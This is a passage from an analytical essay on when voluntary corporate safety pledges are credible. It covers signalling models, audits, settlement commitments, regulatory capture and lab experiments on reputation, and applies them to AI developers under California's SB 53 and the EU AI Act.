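Firms may also go beyond the law to prevent a stricter one. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can press for regulation but find it costly to organise. An industry can deter them by improving its conduct enough that a law would add too little to justify the effort.

For example, suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and cost the industry 8, and campaigning for it would cost consumers 4. If the industry does nothing, consumers campaign and gain 6 on net. If the industry voluntarily takes a step worth 6 to consumers, the law would add only 4, which equals the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign. If the step costs the industry 3, the industry saves 5 compared with the law. Consumers are no worse off, because they avoid the cost of campaigning.

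The size of the voluntary step depends on how easily consumers can organise. If a campaign cost them only 1, the industry would have to offer a step worth 9. If it cost more than 10, they would never campaign and the industry would offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. But growing membership might also reflect direct pressure on firms from customers or neighbours.

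In this account, the voluntary step works because it reduces what consumers would gain from a law, and nobody has to learn anything about the firms. If the step also showed that safety was cheap, it could lead to a stricter rule. An industry that wants to avoid regulation therefore has to do enough to satisfy the public without revealing how much more it could afford.

Lyon's example is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry set up after toxic gas from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An industry survey had found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms. The industry association required all its members to join. One of the programme's aims was to forestall excessive government intervention, but that does not show whether members then behaved better.

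*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) used survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials to test whether modest voluntary steps weaken support for a law. The activists included 2,374 members and supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, as well as people who had signed an online petition about climate change.

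The surveys covered six issues, including plastic packaging, bluefin tuna fishing and fuel efficiency. People first said whether they supported a strict measure, such as requiring every new car to travel at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. They then imagined that all car companies had voluntarily agreed to a lower figure of either 50 or 40, and answered again. In a third version, only half the companies had agreed. According to the supplement by Malhotra and colleagues, the 40-mile figure was close to what existing rules already required, though those rules applied to a company's average and the voluntary standard applied to every car.

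Even modest steps reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. In simulations reported in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation outweighed opponents 68 per cent of the time when companies took no voluntary steps, 16 per cent when all companies took modest steps, and 4 per cent when all took ambitious ones. An industry could therefore get most of the political benefit with much less effort, as long as every company joined.

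The experiments probably overstate what a pledge alone can achieve. Respondents were asked to suppose that companies actually took the steps, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the companies. The percentages also come from simulated political contests, and real ones involve lobbying, news coverage and events such as accidents.

Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that public support for a law requiring a practice could rise when companies announced they were adopting it, although the effect varied with people's political views. The type of law may explain some of the difference from the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which the law went well beyond the voluntary step. Dana and Nadler asked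 about laws that would require what companies were already doing, so the announcement may have made the law look reasonable.

Even if consumers eventually get the same protection, they may have to wait for it. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) models activists, firms and regulators over time and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. It also finds that when no regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, so an early measure may have little to do with the law.

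### What would tell the explanations apart?

An early safety measure is, on its own, weak evidence of good motives. Suppose that out of 100 leading firms, 10 care about the public, 30 have low costs and a rival to hurt, and 60 have no reason to act. If all 40 firms in the first two groups adopt a safeguard early, a regulator that sees a firm adopt it should raise its estimate that the firm cares about the public only from 10 to 25 per cent. The firm's motive may not matter for a decision about a mandate, since a selfish leader's low cost justifies the rule just as well, but it matters a great deal if the regulator is deciding whether to trust the firm's own reports.

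The models suggest further observations that would help.

| What the regulator can look for | Low cost and a rival to hurt | Concern for the public | Heading off a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One efficient firm | Firms with high or low costs | Most of the industry |
| View of a binding rule | Asks for it | Accepts it even without a competitive advantage | Opposes it |
| If a law becomes very unlikely | Drops the measure | Keeps it | Drops it |
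| Sharing the technology cheaply | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees if this brings more firms in |

Denicolò emphasises the firm's attitude to regulation. A firm that adopts a safety measure to prevent a law opposes that law, whereas one that adopts it to signal its low cost may lobby for the law. The order of events is less helpful, because when a strict law follows a voluntary measure, the measure may have prompted it, or the firm may have tried to prevent the law but only made it milder or failed entirely.

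A firm's support for a law does not prove good motives either. Lyon describes how the aluminium company Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level and testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. But it also wanted the law to consider past reductions when allocating emission permits, which would have rewarded Alcoa for acting early.

A better test of motives is whether the firm will share its technology. In the two-firm example, if the leader showed its rival how to run the safeguard at a cost of 2, a mandate would no longer give the leader an advantage. A leader that wanted only to hurt its rival would refuse, while one that cared about the public would have good reason to agree. DuPont's lead in CFC substitutes was valuable because its competitors lacked the technology.

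Some firms act early because customers will pay more for responsible products. Denicolò points out that this works only if the public can see the measure. Customer demand therefore doesn't explain well why firms make changes inside a factory or in materials they sell to one another, but such changes can still serve as a signal to a regulator that inspects the factory.

### Claims of virtue that nobody can check

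Often a firm only describes its good conduct, and outsiders cannot check the description. de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020), in *Nothing but the Truth?*, ask when such claims are credible. In their model, responsible firms invest in social goals and ordinary firms do not, and each firm makes an announcement about its type. Customers pay more for a responsible firm's products, so ordinary firms would copy any announcement that fully set responsible firms apart.

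After the announcement, a firm may obtain evidence of its performance, such as a measurement of its greenhouse gas emissions. It can publish the evidence or say it has none, but it cannot falsify it. A responsible firm publishes its good figures, while an ordinary firm hides its bad ones and hopes to be mistaken for a responsible firm that has no figures. The more likely firms are to have evidence, the more suspicious it is when a firm says it has none.

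Suppose half of all firms are responsible. Customers value a responsible firm that tells the truth at 10, an ordinary firm that admits what it is at 4, and an ordinary firm that lies about it at 1. If only 20 per cent of firms obtain evidence, and every ordinary firm claims to be responsible, a firm that publishes nothing still has a 44 per cent chance of being responsible. Customers value it at 5 on average, so lying is better than admitting the truth. At 50 per cent, lying and honesty are equally profitable. At 80 per cent, only 40 per cent of ordinary firms still lie, and the rest admit what they are. The general threshold is

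γ* = 1 − ((1 − p) / p) × ((H − L) / (R − H)),

where p is the share of responsible firms, R is the value of a responsible firm that tells the truth, H that of an honest ordinary firm and L that of a lying one. If the chance of obtaining evidence, γ, is at or below γ*, every ordinary firm claims to be responsible. Above it, their claims become more truthful as γ rises, even though no firm ever has to publish bad results.

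de Bettignies and colleagues tested this prediction on a British law of 2013 that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but only where it was "practical" to obtain the information. The law gave companies a reason to measure their emissions while leaving them a way to avoid publishing the results. In 2020, only 75 per cent of the 150 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange clearly disclosed them.

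The study compared British companies with companies in 15 other European countries from 2005 to 2015, using an environmental score from 0 to 100 based on what companies said about themselves. It counted the law's effects from 2011, when the government circulated its plans. Until then, the two groups' scores had moved roughly in parallel. British scores ended up about 5 points lower than the comparison predicted, or 3.2 points lower after allowing for fixed differences between companies.

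The result fits the idea that companies exaggerated less once outsiders expected them to have evidence. But the score measures what companies claimed, not which claims were false. Honest companies might also have become more cautious, or something else might have raised scores on the continent. A comparison within Britain supports the idea that exaggeration fell, because the law reduced scores more among companies that had seldom disclosed their emissions than among regular disclosers. Under the model, regular disclosers would be mostly responsible firms with nothing to hide.

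## How can a regulator tell sincere pledges from convenient ones?

A regulator can learn more from pledges by attaching conditions that sincere firms are more willing to meet than opportunistic ones. This is one form of regulatory filtering, which means choosing which pledges to believe, reward, audit or make binding. Suppose that 30 of 100 firms are sincere and that all 30 pledge to let outside experts test their systems. If 42 of the other 70 firms make the same pledge, only 30 of the 72 pledges are sincere. A pledge then raises the probability that a firm is sincere only from 0.30 to 0.42.

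Now suppose the regulator counts a pledge only if the firm also submits to an audit of its safety records, and only 10 per cent of the other firms will do so. The regulator receives 37 pledges, and the probability that a pledging firm is sincere rises to 0.81. If the audit is so burdensome that a third of the sincere firms also decline it, 20 sincere firms and 7 others remain, so the probability falls to 0.74 and the regulator loses ten sincere pledges. It also learns less from a refusal, because ten of the 73 firms that stay out are sincere.

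According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the same voluntary safety accord with President Trump in autumn 2026. Because all six signed, a regulator can't use the signatures to tell these companies apart.

The filter that gives the highest probability that a firm is sincere is not always the best one. Suppose a milder audit attracts all 30 sincere firms and 30 per cent of the opportunistic ones, or 21 firms. Suppose also that light oversight of a sincere firm is worth 1 to the public. If light oversight of an opportunistic firm does 0.5 of harm, the milder audit has a net benefit of 19.5 and the burdensome one 16.5. If it does 1 of harm, the net benefits are 9 and 13. A regulator should accept the loss of some sincere firms only when misplaced trust does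 a lot of harm.

### Do rewards attract imitators?

Rewarding pledges gives opportunistic firms a reason to make them. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the reward and what a firm must do to get it. Suppose there are 30 sincere firms, and the audit costs 20 of them 2 each and the other ten, which are small, 4 each. Seven opportunistic firms have tidy records and would also pay 2 each. The remaining 63 opportunistic firms would have to fix their shortcuts and would pay 7 each.

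Increasing the reward improves this filter only up to a point. If the reward is light oversight worth 3 to a firm, 20 sincere firms and seven others come forward, so the probability that a participating firm is sincere is 0.74. A reward worth 5 also attracts the ten small sincere firms but no more opportunistic ones, which raises the probability to 0.81. A reward worth 8 attracts all 100 firms, so the filter no longer screens any out and the probability falls to 0.30, the share of sincere firms in the whole group.

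The excessive reward still does some good, since 63 firms have fixed their shortcuts to get it. If the regulator had rewarded the pledge alone, the imitators would have changed nothing. The regulator could also withhold the reward until a firm passes the audit, though a firm that passes may still behave badly later.

van Beusekom (2011), in *Improving Public Value in Regulatory Enforcement*, argues that a credible signal to a regulator must be relevant, verifiable, costly and extra costly for firms with poor compliance. The last requirement is the single-crossing condition, applied here to a regulator that is deciding whom to investigate.

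### Four ways to pay for credibility

How much a cost reveals about a firm's sincerity depends on when the firm incurs it and whether the firm can avoid it by keeping its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It uses Quek's (2021) classification of costly signals, which also applies to firms.

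| Signal | When the firm pays | Example of a safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | It signs a contract with a penalty for releasing an untested system |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does later | It builds a testing laboratory that has no other use |
| Installment cost | In stages, whatever it does later | It pays resident evaluators every year |
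| Reducible cost | At the start, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | It pays a deposit that the regulator returns after the promised tests |

Sunk and installment costs work well as signals when the type the observer hopes to find also values the prize more. In a crisis between states, for example, mobilising troops is good evidence of resolve because a country that cares little about the dispute would not pay to do it. With a safety pledge, however, an opportunistic firm may value the regulator's trust more than a sincere firm does, because it can abuse that trust. Suppose light oversight is worth 5 to either type, and an opportunistic firm can gain another 4 by breaking its pledge. If the regulator demanded a laboratory costing 6, only opportunistic firms would build it, for a net gain of 3.

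A penalty or a deposit of 6 costs a sincere firm nothing in the end. An opportunistic firm that expects to be caught also keeps its pledge, because breaking it would gain 4 but lose 6. The regulator still doesn't know which type of firm it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to, because both types keep their pledges. If it detects only half of all breaches, the expected penalty falls to 3, and the opportunistic firm breaks its pledge unless the penalty is raised above 8. With a deposit, the regulator already holds the money if the firm goes bankrupt, but the amount may be too much for a small sincere firm to tie up.

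Many measures combine several of these costs. Resident evaluators are an installment cost, but they also make a breach easier to detect, which strengthens any penalty. Patell and Guest expect costs that only convey information to be weak when the stakes are high, because an aggressive state could bear them and wait. They favour costs that change the later incentive, although these might have to be very large if a state's power grew or its intentions changed.

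### Commitments from firms under investigation

Firms often make promises only after a regulator has begun to suspect them. Under a 2003 reform of European competition law, a firm under investigation can offer remedies. If the European Commission accepts them, they become binding, and the Commission closes the case without a fine or a finding that the firm broke the law. Between 2004 and 2013, it ended 27 of its 47 cases on abuse of market dominance this way. Supporters say commitments bring quick and certain results, but critics say firms will try more dubious practices if they can escape a fine by promising to change.

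*Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments* (Polo and Rey, 2022) models this choice. A firm knows whether a profitable practice is harmful, but the regulator does not. An investigation is costly and may fail to find proof against a harmful practice, but it never leads to a conviction for a harmless one. The firm can offer to scale the practice back by any amount, which reduces the firm's profit from it and its effect on the public in the same proportion.

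Suppose half of all potential practices are harmless and worth 4 to the public, and the other half are harmful and cost it 10. An investigation costs 2, of which the firm bears 0.2, and finds proof against a harmful practice half the time. A firm earns 1 from a practice, minus a set-up cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the regulator finds proof, the firm loses its profit and pays a further 0.4.

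Without commitments, the regulator investigates about 43 per cent of cases in equilibrium. Firms go ahead with 91 per cent of harmless practices and 61 per cent of harmful ones. With commitments, there is an equilibrium in which every firm that goes ahead offers to scale its practice back by a sixth. The regulator accepts because an investigation would be no better for the public on average. Firms with harmless practices also make the offer, since refusing would look suspicious and lead to an investigation that would leave them slightly worse off than scaling back. Both kinds of firm go ahead 83 per cent of the time in this equilibrium.

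Polo and Rey distinguish two effects of commitments. The deterrence effect is the change in how many practices firms try in total, which here rises from 76 to 83 in every 100. The screening effect is the change in the gap between how often firms try harmless practices and how often they try harmful ones, and here that gap disappears. The public's average loss per potential practice rises from about 1.2 to 2.1, even though each commitment looks reasonable once a case is open.

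When the regulator starts out much more suspicious, only firms with harmful practices offer commitments, and only some of the time. An offer is evidence of guilt, but the regulator accepts it because the remedy is worth as much to it as an investigation with an uncertain outcome. Polo and Rey find that commitments weaken enforcement and reduce welfare when a practice is very likely to be harmful. For practices less likely to be harmful, the effect can be positive or negative.

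A regulator might do better by announcing in advance which cases it will refuse to settle. Polo and Rey cite work by Choné and colleagues, who found that the best such policy may not be credible, because the regulator will be tempted to settle once it has a case in front of it. An AI regulator would face the same temptation if a developer that had released a risky system offered to improve its safeguards.

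### Inspecting firms, and inspecting the inspectors

A regulator can also check whether firms keep their pledges, but how often it checks will depend on how much it already trusts them. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, model a principal that repeatedly decides whether to approve an agent, as when a donor decides whether to keep paying aid. The agent's quality changes over time and depends on its effort, and the principal can observe it only through a costly inspection. Trust here is the belief that quality is currently high, so it can decline even if the agent's motives never change.

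After each inspection, the regulator stops inspecting for a while. If the result was good, it trusts the firm without checking, so the firm makes no effort. Suppose a firm that makes no effort has a serious lapse once in four years on average. One year after passing an inspection, it has a 78 per cent chance of still being in good order, and after two years a 61 per cent chance. Once trust has fallen far enough, the regulator starts to inspect at random, and the firm resumes some effort.

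After a bad result, the principal withdraws approval. The relationship may then end, because the agent sees no point in improving if nobody will check, and the principal sees no point in checking if the agent has not improved. It may also recover, with the agent working at full effort until a scheduled inspection. Talking helps at this stage because both sides gain from coordinating on the recovery, but it doesn't help when trust is high, because their interests are then too far apart.

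Achim and Knoepfle also find that cheaper inspections can reduce effort. A principal that can check cheaply may check so often that the relationship is worth less to the agent, which then has less reason to work to preserve it. The cycles arise because the principal cannot commit to a schedule. If it could, it might inspect at a fixed rate, even when it was confident of what it would find, and the agent would always work. A rule that prevented a regulator from skipping checks on firms it trusted could therefore help it get firms to keep their pledges between inspections.

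Firms also form beliefs about whether the regulator is diligent. *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* (Özdoğan and Barlo, 2021) models a patient regulator that faces a series of short-lived firms. The regulator can build a reputation for diligence that keeps all later firms honest. It can then stop auditing, because no firm misbehaves and so none discovers that the audits have stopped. This fails against a single long-lived firm that occasionally tests the regulator by misbehaving. Each time the firm gets away with a breach, it becomes more confident that the regulator is not auditing. A regulator of a few large AI developers is closer to this second case, so its reputation could not replace inspections for long.

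A regulator that relies on outside auditors has to decide what to tell the public about their quality. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2018), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, find that publishing everything can make auditors less diligent. In their model, a good auditor always detects a manager's manipulation, while a strategic one detects it only if it makes a costly effort. The more likely the manager thinks he is to be caught, the less he manipulates. If a strategic auditor makes no effort, manipulation is at half its maximum when the auditor has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and at a tenth of its maximum when the chance is 90 per cent.

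A strategic monitor with an excellent reputation can relax because there is little manipulation left to cause a visible loss. One with a very poor reputation may also relax because it has little to protect. When the cost of effort is moderate, the monitor works hardest if its reputation is between these extremes. If the regulator reveals the monitor's true quality, either at once or after a fixed delay, the monitor makes no effort because it has no uncertain reputation to work for. Publishing only good news is worse than publishing nothing.

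Disclosing what kind of monitor it is dealing with, at random times, can help a regulator. The regulator should look for evidence that a monitor is bad when its reputation is fairly low and that it is good when its reputation is fairly high, which keeps a strategic monitor's reputation in the middle for longer. When the monitor's reputation is very high, the regulator should disclose nothing, as a reward for past work. These results apply only to disclosing the kind of monitor, which never changes in the model. They do not show that a regulator should hide an auditor's individual reports, which others could use to judge its work case by case.

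### Punishing only those who pledged

A regulator may want to punish broken pledges without punishing firms that never made any. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines this policy in a model of two developers racing to build a valuable AI system. Safe development is slower and costs more, but unsafe development may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whatever strategy has earned others the most.

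If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do better by taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without pressure. Between those figures, safety would be better for the group, but competition leads developers to neglect it. Punishing all unsafe work would help in this middle range but do harm below 33 per cent. Early in a technology's history, a regulator may not know which range applies.

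In Han and colleagues' alternative, developers can agree before the race to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer breaks it, its rival or an outside institution slows it down, but a developer that openly refuses faces no sanction. The model includes imitators that agree and then work unsafely. Sanctioning them produced more safety in the middle range than punishment without agreements, and it left developers free to take risks in the lowest range.

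The policy works only if firms have a reason to pledge, which a regulator would have to supply. In the model, some developers work safely only if their partner has also pledged, so refusing to pledge makes a partner more likely to work unsafely. If a regulator fined firms that broke their pledges but treated firms that kept them the same as firms that never pledged, firms could avoid the fines by pledging nothing. Firms that wanted the good publicity could make promises too vague to break. The model also leaves out harm to anyone except the developers. If a disaster would hurt the public too, society should tolerate unsafe work in a narrower range of cases, and exempting firms that refuse to pledge would be harder to defend.

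### From pledges to duties

California no longer lets the largest AI developers pledge nothing. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that also have yearly revenues above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a collection of AI policies, includes the legislature's reasoning that major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough.

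Each large developer must now write, publish and comply with its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In terms of the four signals, the law ties the hands of firms that previously risked only their reputations.

Every large developer must publish a framework, so a regulator can no longer infer a firm's motives from publication alone, though the content may still help. The law sets the topics a framework must cover but lets the firm choose most of the standards, so an opportunistic firm can promise little. A sincere firm also has a reason to promise less than it plans to do, since a stricter promise exposes it to penalties if something goes wrong. Under the law, firms may make weaker promises but keep more of them. They can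 also weaken a framework later, with less risk of a penalty than if they broke it, by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest firm with the full set of duties. A firm that could save $5 million by skipping a promised test would gain by skipping it even if it were certain to pay one such penalty, unless it feared for its reputation or expected other legal action. California took such action in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public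 nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which do not depend on a firm having made a pledge.

The state has since added a filter based on audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Developers do not have to get an audit, but having one can help reduce their liability for harm. This rewards a costly signal, but the signal will separate careful developers from careless ones only if audits are harder for careless developers to pass. Auditors will have to register with the state and must not have interests that could impair their objectivity. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, though Newsom then ordered officials to bring some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

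SB 53 has also influenced laws in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity for independent assessment and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

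The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it will focus on whether firms that sign the code follow it, and that these firms benefit from "increased trust". Firms that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

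A signature by itself commits a firm to little, because the firm can withdraw it at any time. Its force comes from the law, which binds the firm whether or not it signs. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 21 organisations in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security and must meet its copyright and transparency duties in other ways. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a firm neglects safety, since the firm may object to a different part of the code.

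The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists its powers to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The office was thus sorting firms by their conduct as well as their signed commitments. Another set of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies that received them, so outsiders cannot tell whether signing the code led to lighter treatment.

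### What if the regulator is captured?

All of these filters assume that the regulator wants to separate sincere firms from opportunistic ones, but a captured regulator may prefer to let opportunistic firms through. Suppose a benevolent regulator runs the audit properly and approves 37 firms, 30 of them sincere, while a captured one approves all 72 that pledge. If the public thinks the two kinds of regulator are equally likely, an approved firm has only a 55 per cent chance of being sincere, compared with 81 per cent under a regulator known to be benevolent, so sincere firms lose much of the credibility they paid for.

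The share of firms that pass would help the public tell the regulators apart only if the public knew roughly how many firms deserved to pass. A captured regulator could also make its filter too strict. If the large firms that influence it wanted to keep out competitors, it could demand an audit that small sincere firms could not afford. The audit would then be intended to exclude sincere firms like the ten lost in the opening example, and the regulator could defend the strict standard as concern for safety.

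An inspector can be compromised even if the agency is not. In 2014, an accident at a coal mine in Soma, Turkey, killed 301 people. Court proceedings later revealed that a government auditor responsible for the mine also worked for the company that owned it. Özdoğan and Barlo cite the case as an example of weak oversight. California's ban on conflicts of interest among AI auditors addresses this danger, but not the danger that officials themselves will favour the industry.

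Industry can also influence a filter while lawmakers are designing it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by technology companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 53 left out a section on third-party audits that had been in an earlier Californian bill, which Newsom vetoed. Lobbying does not prove capture, since a benevolent legislator might also drop an audit requirement that would burden too many careful firms. But a firm that passes a weak filter has shown little about its motives, whoever weakened it.

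## Do people and regulators signal their motives as the models predict?

In laboratory games, people who stand to gain by cheating behave well at first and cheat near the end, as the models predict. But they stay honest longer than predicted, and when the stakes change, they do not adjust as the models imply. Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot assign motives to a regulator, so they look for signs of reputation in how it acts and how firms respond.

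### Borrowers who repay until the end is near

The best-known test, Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), had participants play a lending game. A borrower dealt with eight lenders in turn, and everyone could see what had happened in earlier rounds. Each lender decided whether to make a loan, and a borrower who received one either repaid it or defaulted. The experimenters gave most borrowers payoffs that favoured default and a known share of them payoffs that favoured repayment. They therefore controlled both the motives and the prior, which nobody can observe in a real regulator or firm.

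*Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (Schmidt, 1994), a doctoral thesis that re-analysed the data, gives the payoffs for sessions in which 33 per cent of borrowers preferred to repay. A lender received 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted and received 10 for refusing the loan. An opportunistic borrower received 150 for defaulting, 60 for repaying and 10 if there was no loan. In the last round, a lender should therefore lend only if at least 79 per cent sure that the borrower prefers to repay. The lender can be less sure in earlier rounds, when opportunistic borrowers still have a reason to repay.

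Solving this game backwards from the last round gives the following predictions. Every borrower repays in the first three rounds. In rounds four to eight, an opportunistic borrower who has always repaid and receives another loan defaults with a probability of 20, 35, 42, 56 and 100 per cent respectively. From the fifth round on, a borrower who has just repaid gets another loan about 64 per cent of the time. Lenders never lend to anyone who has defaulted.

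Once participants had played the eight-round game many times, their behaviour roughly followed this pattern. Defaults rose almost steadily from round to round, and lending was often close to the prediction, although some lenders lent to borrowers who had already defaulted. The main discrepancy was that borrowers repaid more often than predicted and kept repaying until later in the game.

Camerer and Weigelt explained this with a "homemade" prior. Lenders may have believed that some of the borrowers given a reason to default would repay anyway, and an estimate of 17 per cent fitted the data best. In the sessions described above, 67 of every 100 borrowers were opportunistic, and 17 per cent of 67 is about 11. Adding these 11 raises the lenders' initial belief from 33 to 44 per cent and delays the first predicted defaults from the fourth round to the fifth.

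The experimenters also ran sessions in which no borrowers were paid to prefer repayment. The reasoning that stops Selten's chain store from fighting implies that nobody should lend in these sessions. Participants still behaved as if some borrowers were honest, and a homemade prior of about 17 per cent again fit best.

Kreps and Wilson had warned that a modeller can produce almost any outcome by choosing the right doubt, so it matters that three different designs gave a similar figure. However, Schmidt points out that the estimate for each design used only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. When he used all the rounds, the adjustment needed to fit the data varied in size across designs.

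His estimates also suggest that participants needed time to learn the game. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the standard equilibrium explained the data no better than random choice. With a homemade prior added, the estimated share of random moves fell from 48 per cent in the first third of the sessions to 19 per cent in the last third. In the later data, a version in which some borrowers actually repaid regardless of their payoffs fitted slightly better than one in which lenders only believed that some would. The lenders may therefore have had a fairly accurate belief about how many people dislike cheating.

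### A prediction that fails

A harder test is whether behaviour changes as the models predict when the payoffs change. In a partly pooling equilibrium like the one in the pledge game, how often each side cheats or trusts should depend on the other side's payoffs, not its own.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested such a prediction. They first used payoffs from the earlier lending experiment and obtained similar results. They then reduced what an opportunistic borrower received for defaulting. In theory, lenders should lend less often, but borrowers should default as often as before because the lenders' payoffs have not changed. If default paid 100 instead of 150, the predicted chance of a loan after a repayment would fall from 64 to 44 per cent.

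According to Schmidt, the data contradicted both predictions, because participants responded systematically to the new payoffs but not in the direction the theory predicted. A homemade prior cannot explain this, because it affects when borrowers begin to default, not how each side should respond to the payoffs. Ochs and Neral also found that the size of the homemade prior in the earlier experiment was inconsistent with their estimates.

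The two experiments differed in other ways. In the later one, the game lasted six rounds, a borrower faced the same lender throughout, and the experimenters automatically repaid loans on behalf of honest borrowers. A lender who expects to meet the same borrower again might lend early to encourage repayment. These differences could explain why the estimates of the homemade prior disagree. They are less likely to explain the failed predictions, because those concern a change of payoffs within the later experiment. People may react to their own payoffs more directly than a partly pooling equilibrium allows.

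These results give a regulator good reason to expect that some opportunistic firms will behave well early and break their word later, but much less reason to rely on the formula r = g / G to predict how trust will change when the gains from abusing it grow.

Schmidt also reports on a chain-store game experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin. Incumbents built reputations whether or not the experimenters included "strong" types, so behaviour did not unravel as Selten's argument requires when there are none. But the details persistently differed from the equilibrium, and a homemade prior like the one in the lending game did not explain the differences.

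McKelvey and Palfrey had more success explaining play in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. If players are fully informed, theory again predicts that cooperation will unravel from the last move back to the first. Their data supported a model that combines uncertainty about the other player's type with occasional mistakes, although players' beliefs were biased in much the same way as in the lending game.

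The possibility of mistakes can also explain why a lender might lend after a default. In Schmidt's version of the lending game, players know that any action may go wrong, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. Suppose honest borrowers default by accident 5 per cent of the time and opportunistic ones default half the time. After one default, lenders who thought a borrower 90 per cent likely to be honest would lower their estimate to 47 per cent, while those who started at 50 per cent would lower it to 9 per cent. Lenders may therefore lend again to a borrower with a good record but not to one without. However, the amount of error needed to fit the data also varied between designs.

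### Do people hide their views in public?

Morris's model predicts that concern for reputation will make honest people say less informative things. Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested a related idea on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects such as removing Confederate statues, paying reparations for slavery and using people's preferred pronouns. One group was assured that their answers would remain anonymous, while the other was given hints that fellow students might see their answers and names.

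On average, students in the second group gave answers 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that other students considered more acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals. The gap between liberals' views and everyone else's was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

Listeners can lose information from this shift if its size varies between students. If every student added 2 points to the private answer, a listener could subtract 2 and recover it. But if half the students added 2 points and the other half added none, a public answer of 7 could come from a private answer of 5 or 7. Braghieri therefore measured how well the answers predicted the students' demographic characteristics and their choices when money was at stake. By one measure, public answers contained 25 to 50 per cent less information about these than private answers did.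 Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, gives the estimate in the published version (Braghieri 2024) as 30 to 50 per cent.

Braghieri tested whether real listeners allow for such distortions, as Morris's official does, by paying other students for accurate predictions of the results. These students estimated the average gap between public and private answers fairly well, but most did not realise that it depended mainly on political views. They also thought that publicly agreeing with certain statements revealed much more about a speaker's politics than it did. The audience therefore lost some information because speakers hid their views, and then drew mistaken conclusions from what remained.

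The survey varied what students believed about their anonymity, so it provides good evidence that an audience changes what people say. But it does not isolate Morris's mechanism, in which an adviser distorts her advice to keep her influence over later decisions, because a student may simply want to be liked or to avoid an argument. Students also had no professional duty to be accurate, and nobody was going to act on their answers. An expert evaluator whose report leads to a high-stakes decision might feel more pressure either to tell the truth or to protect a career.

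### Are new policymakers tougher?

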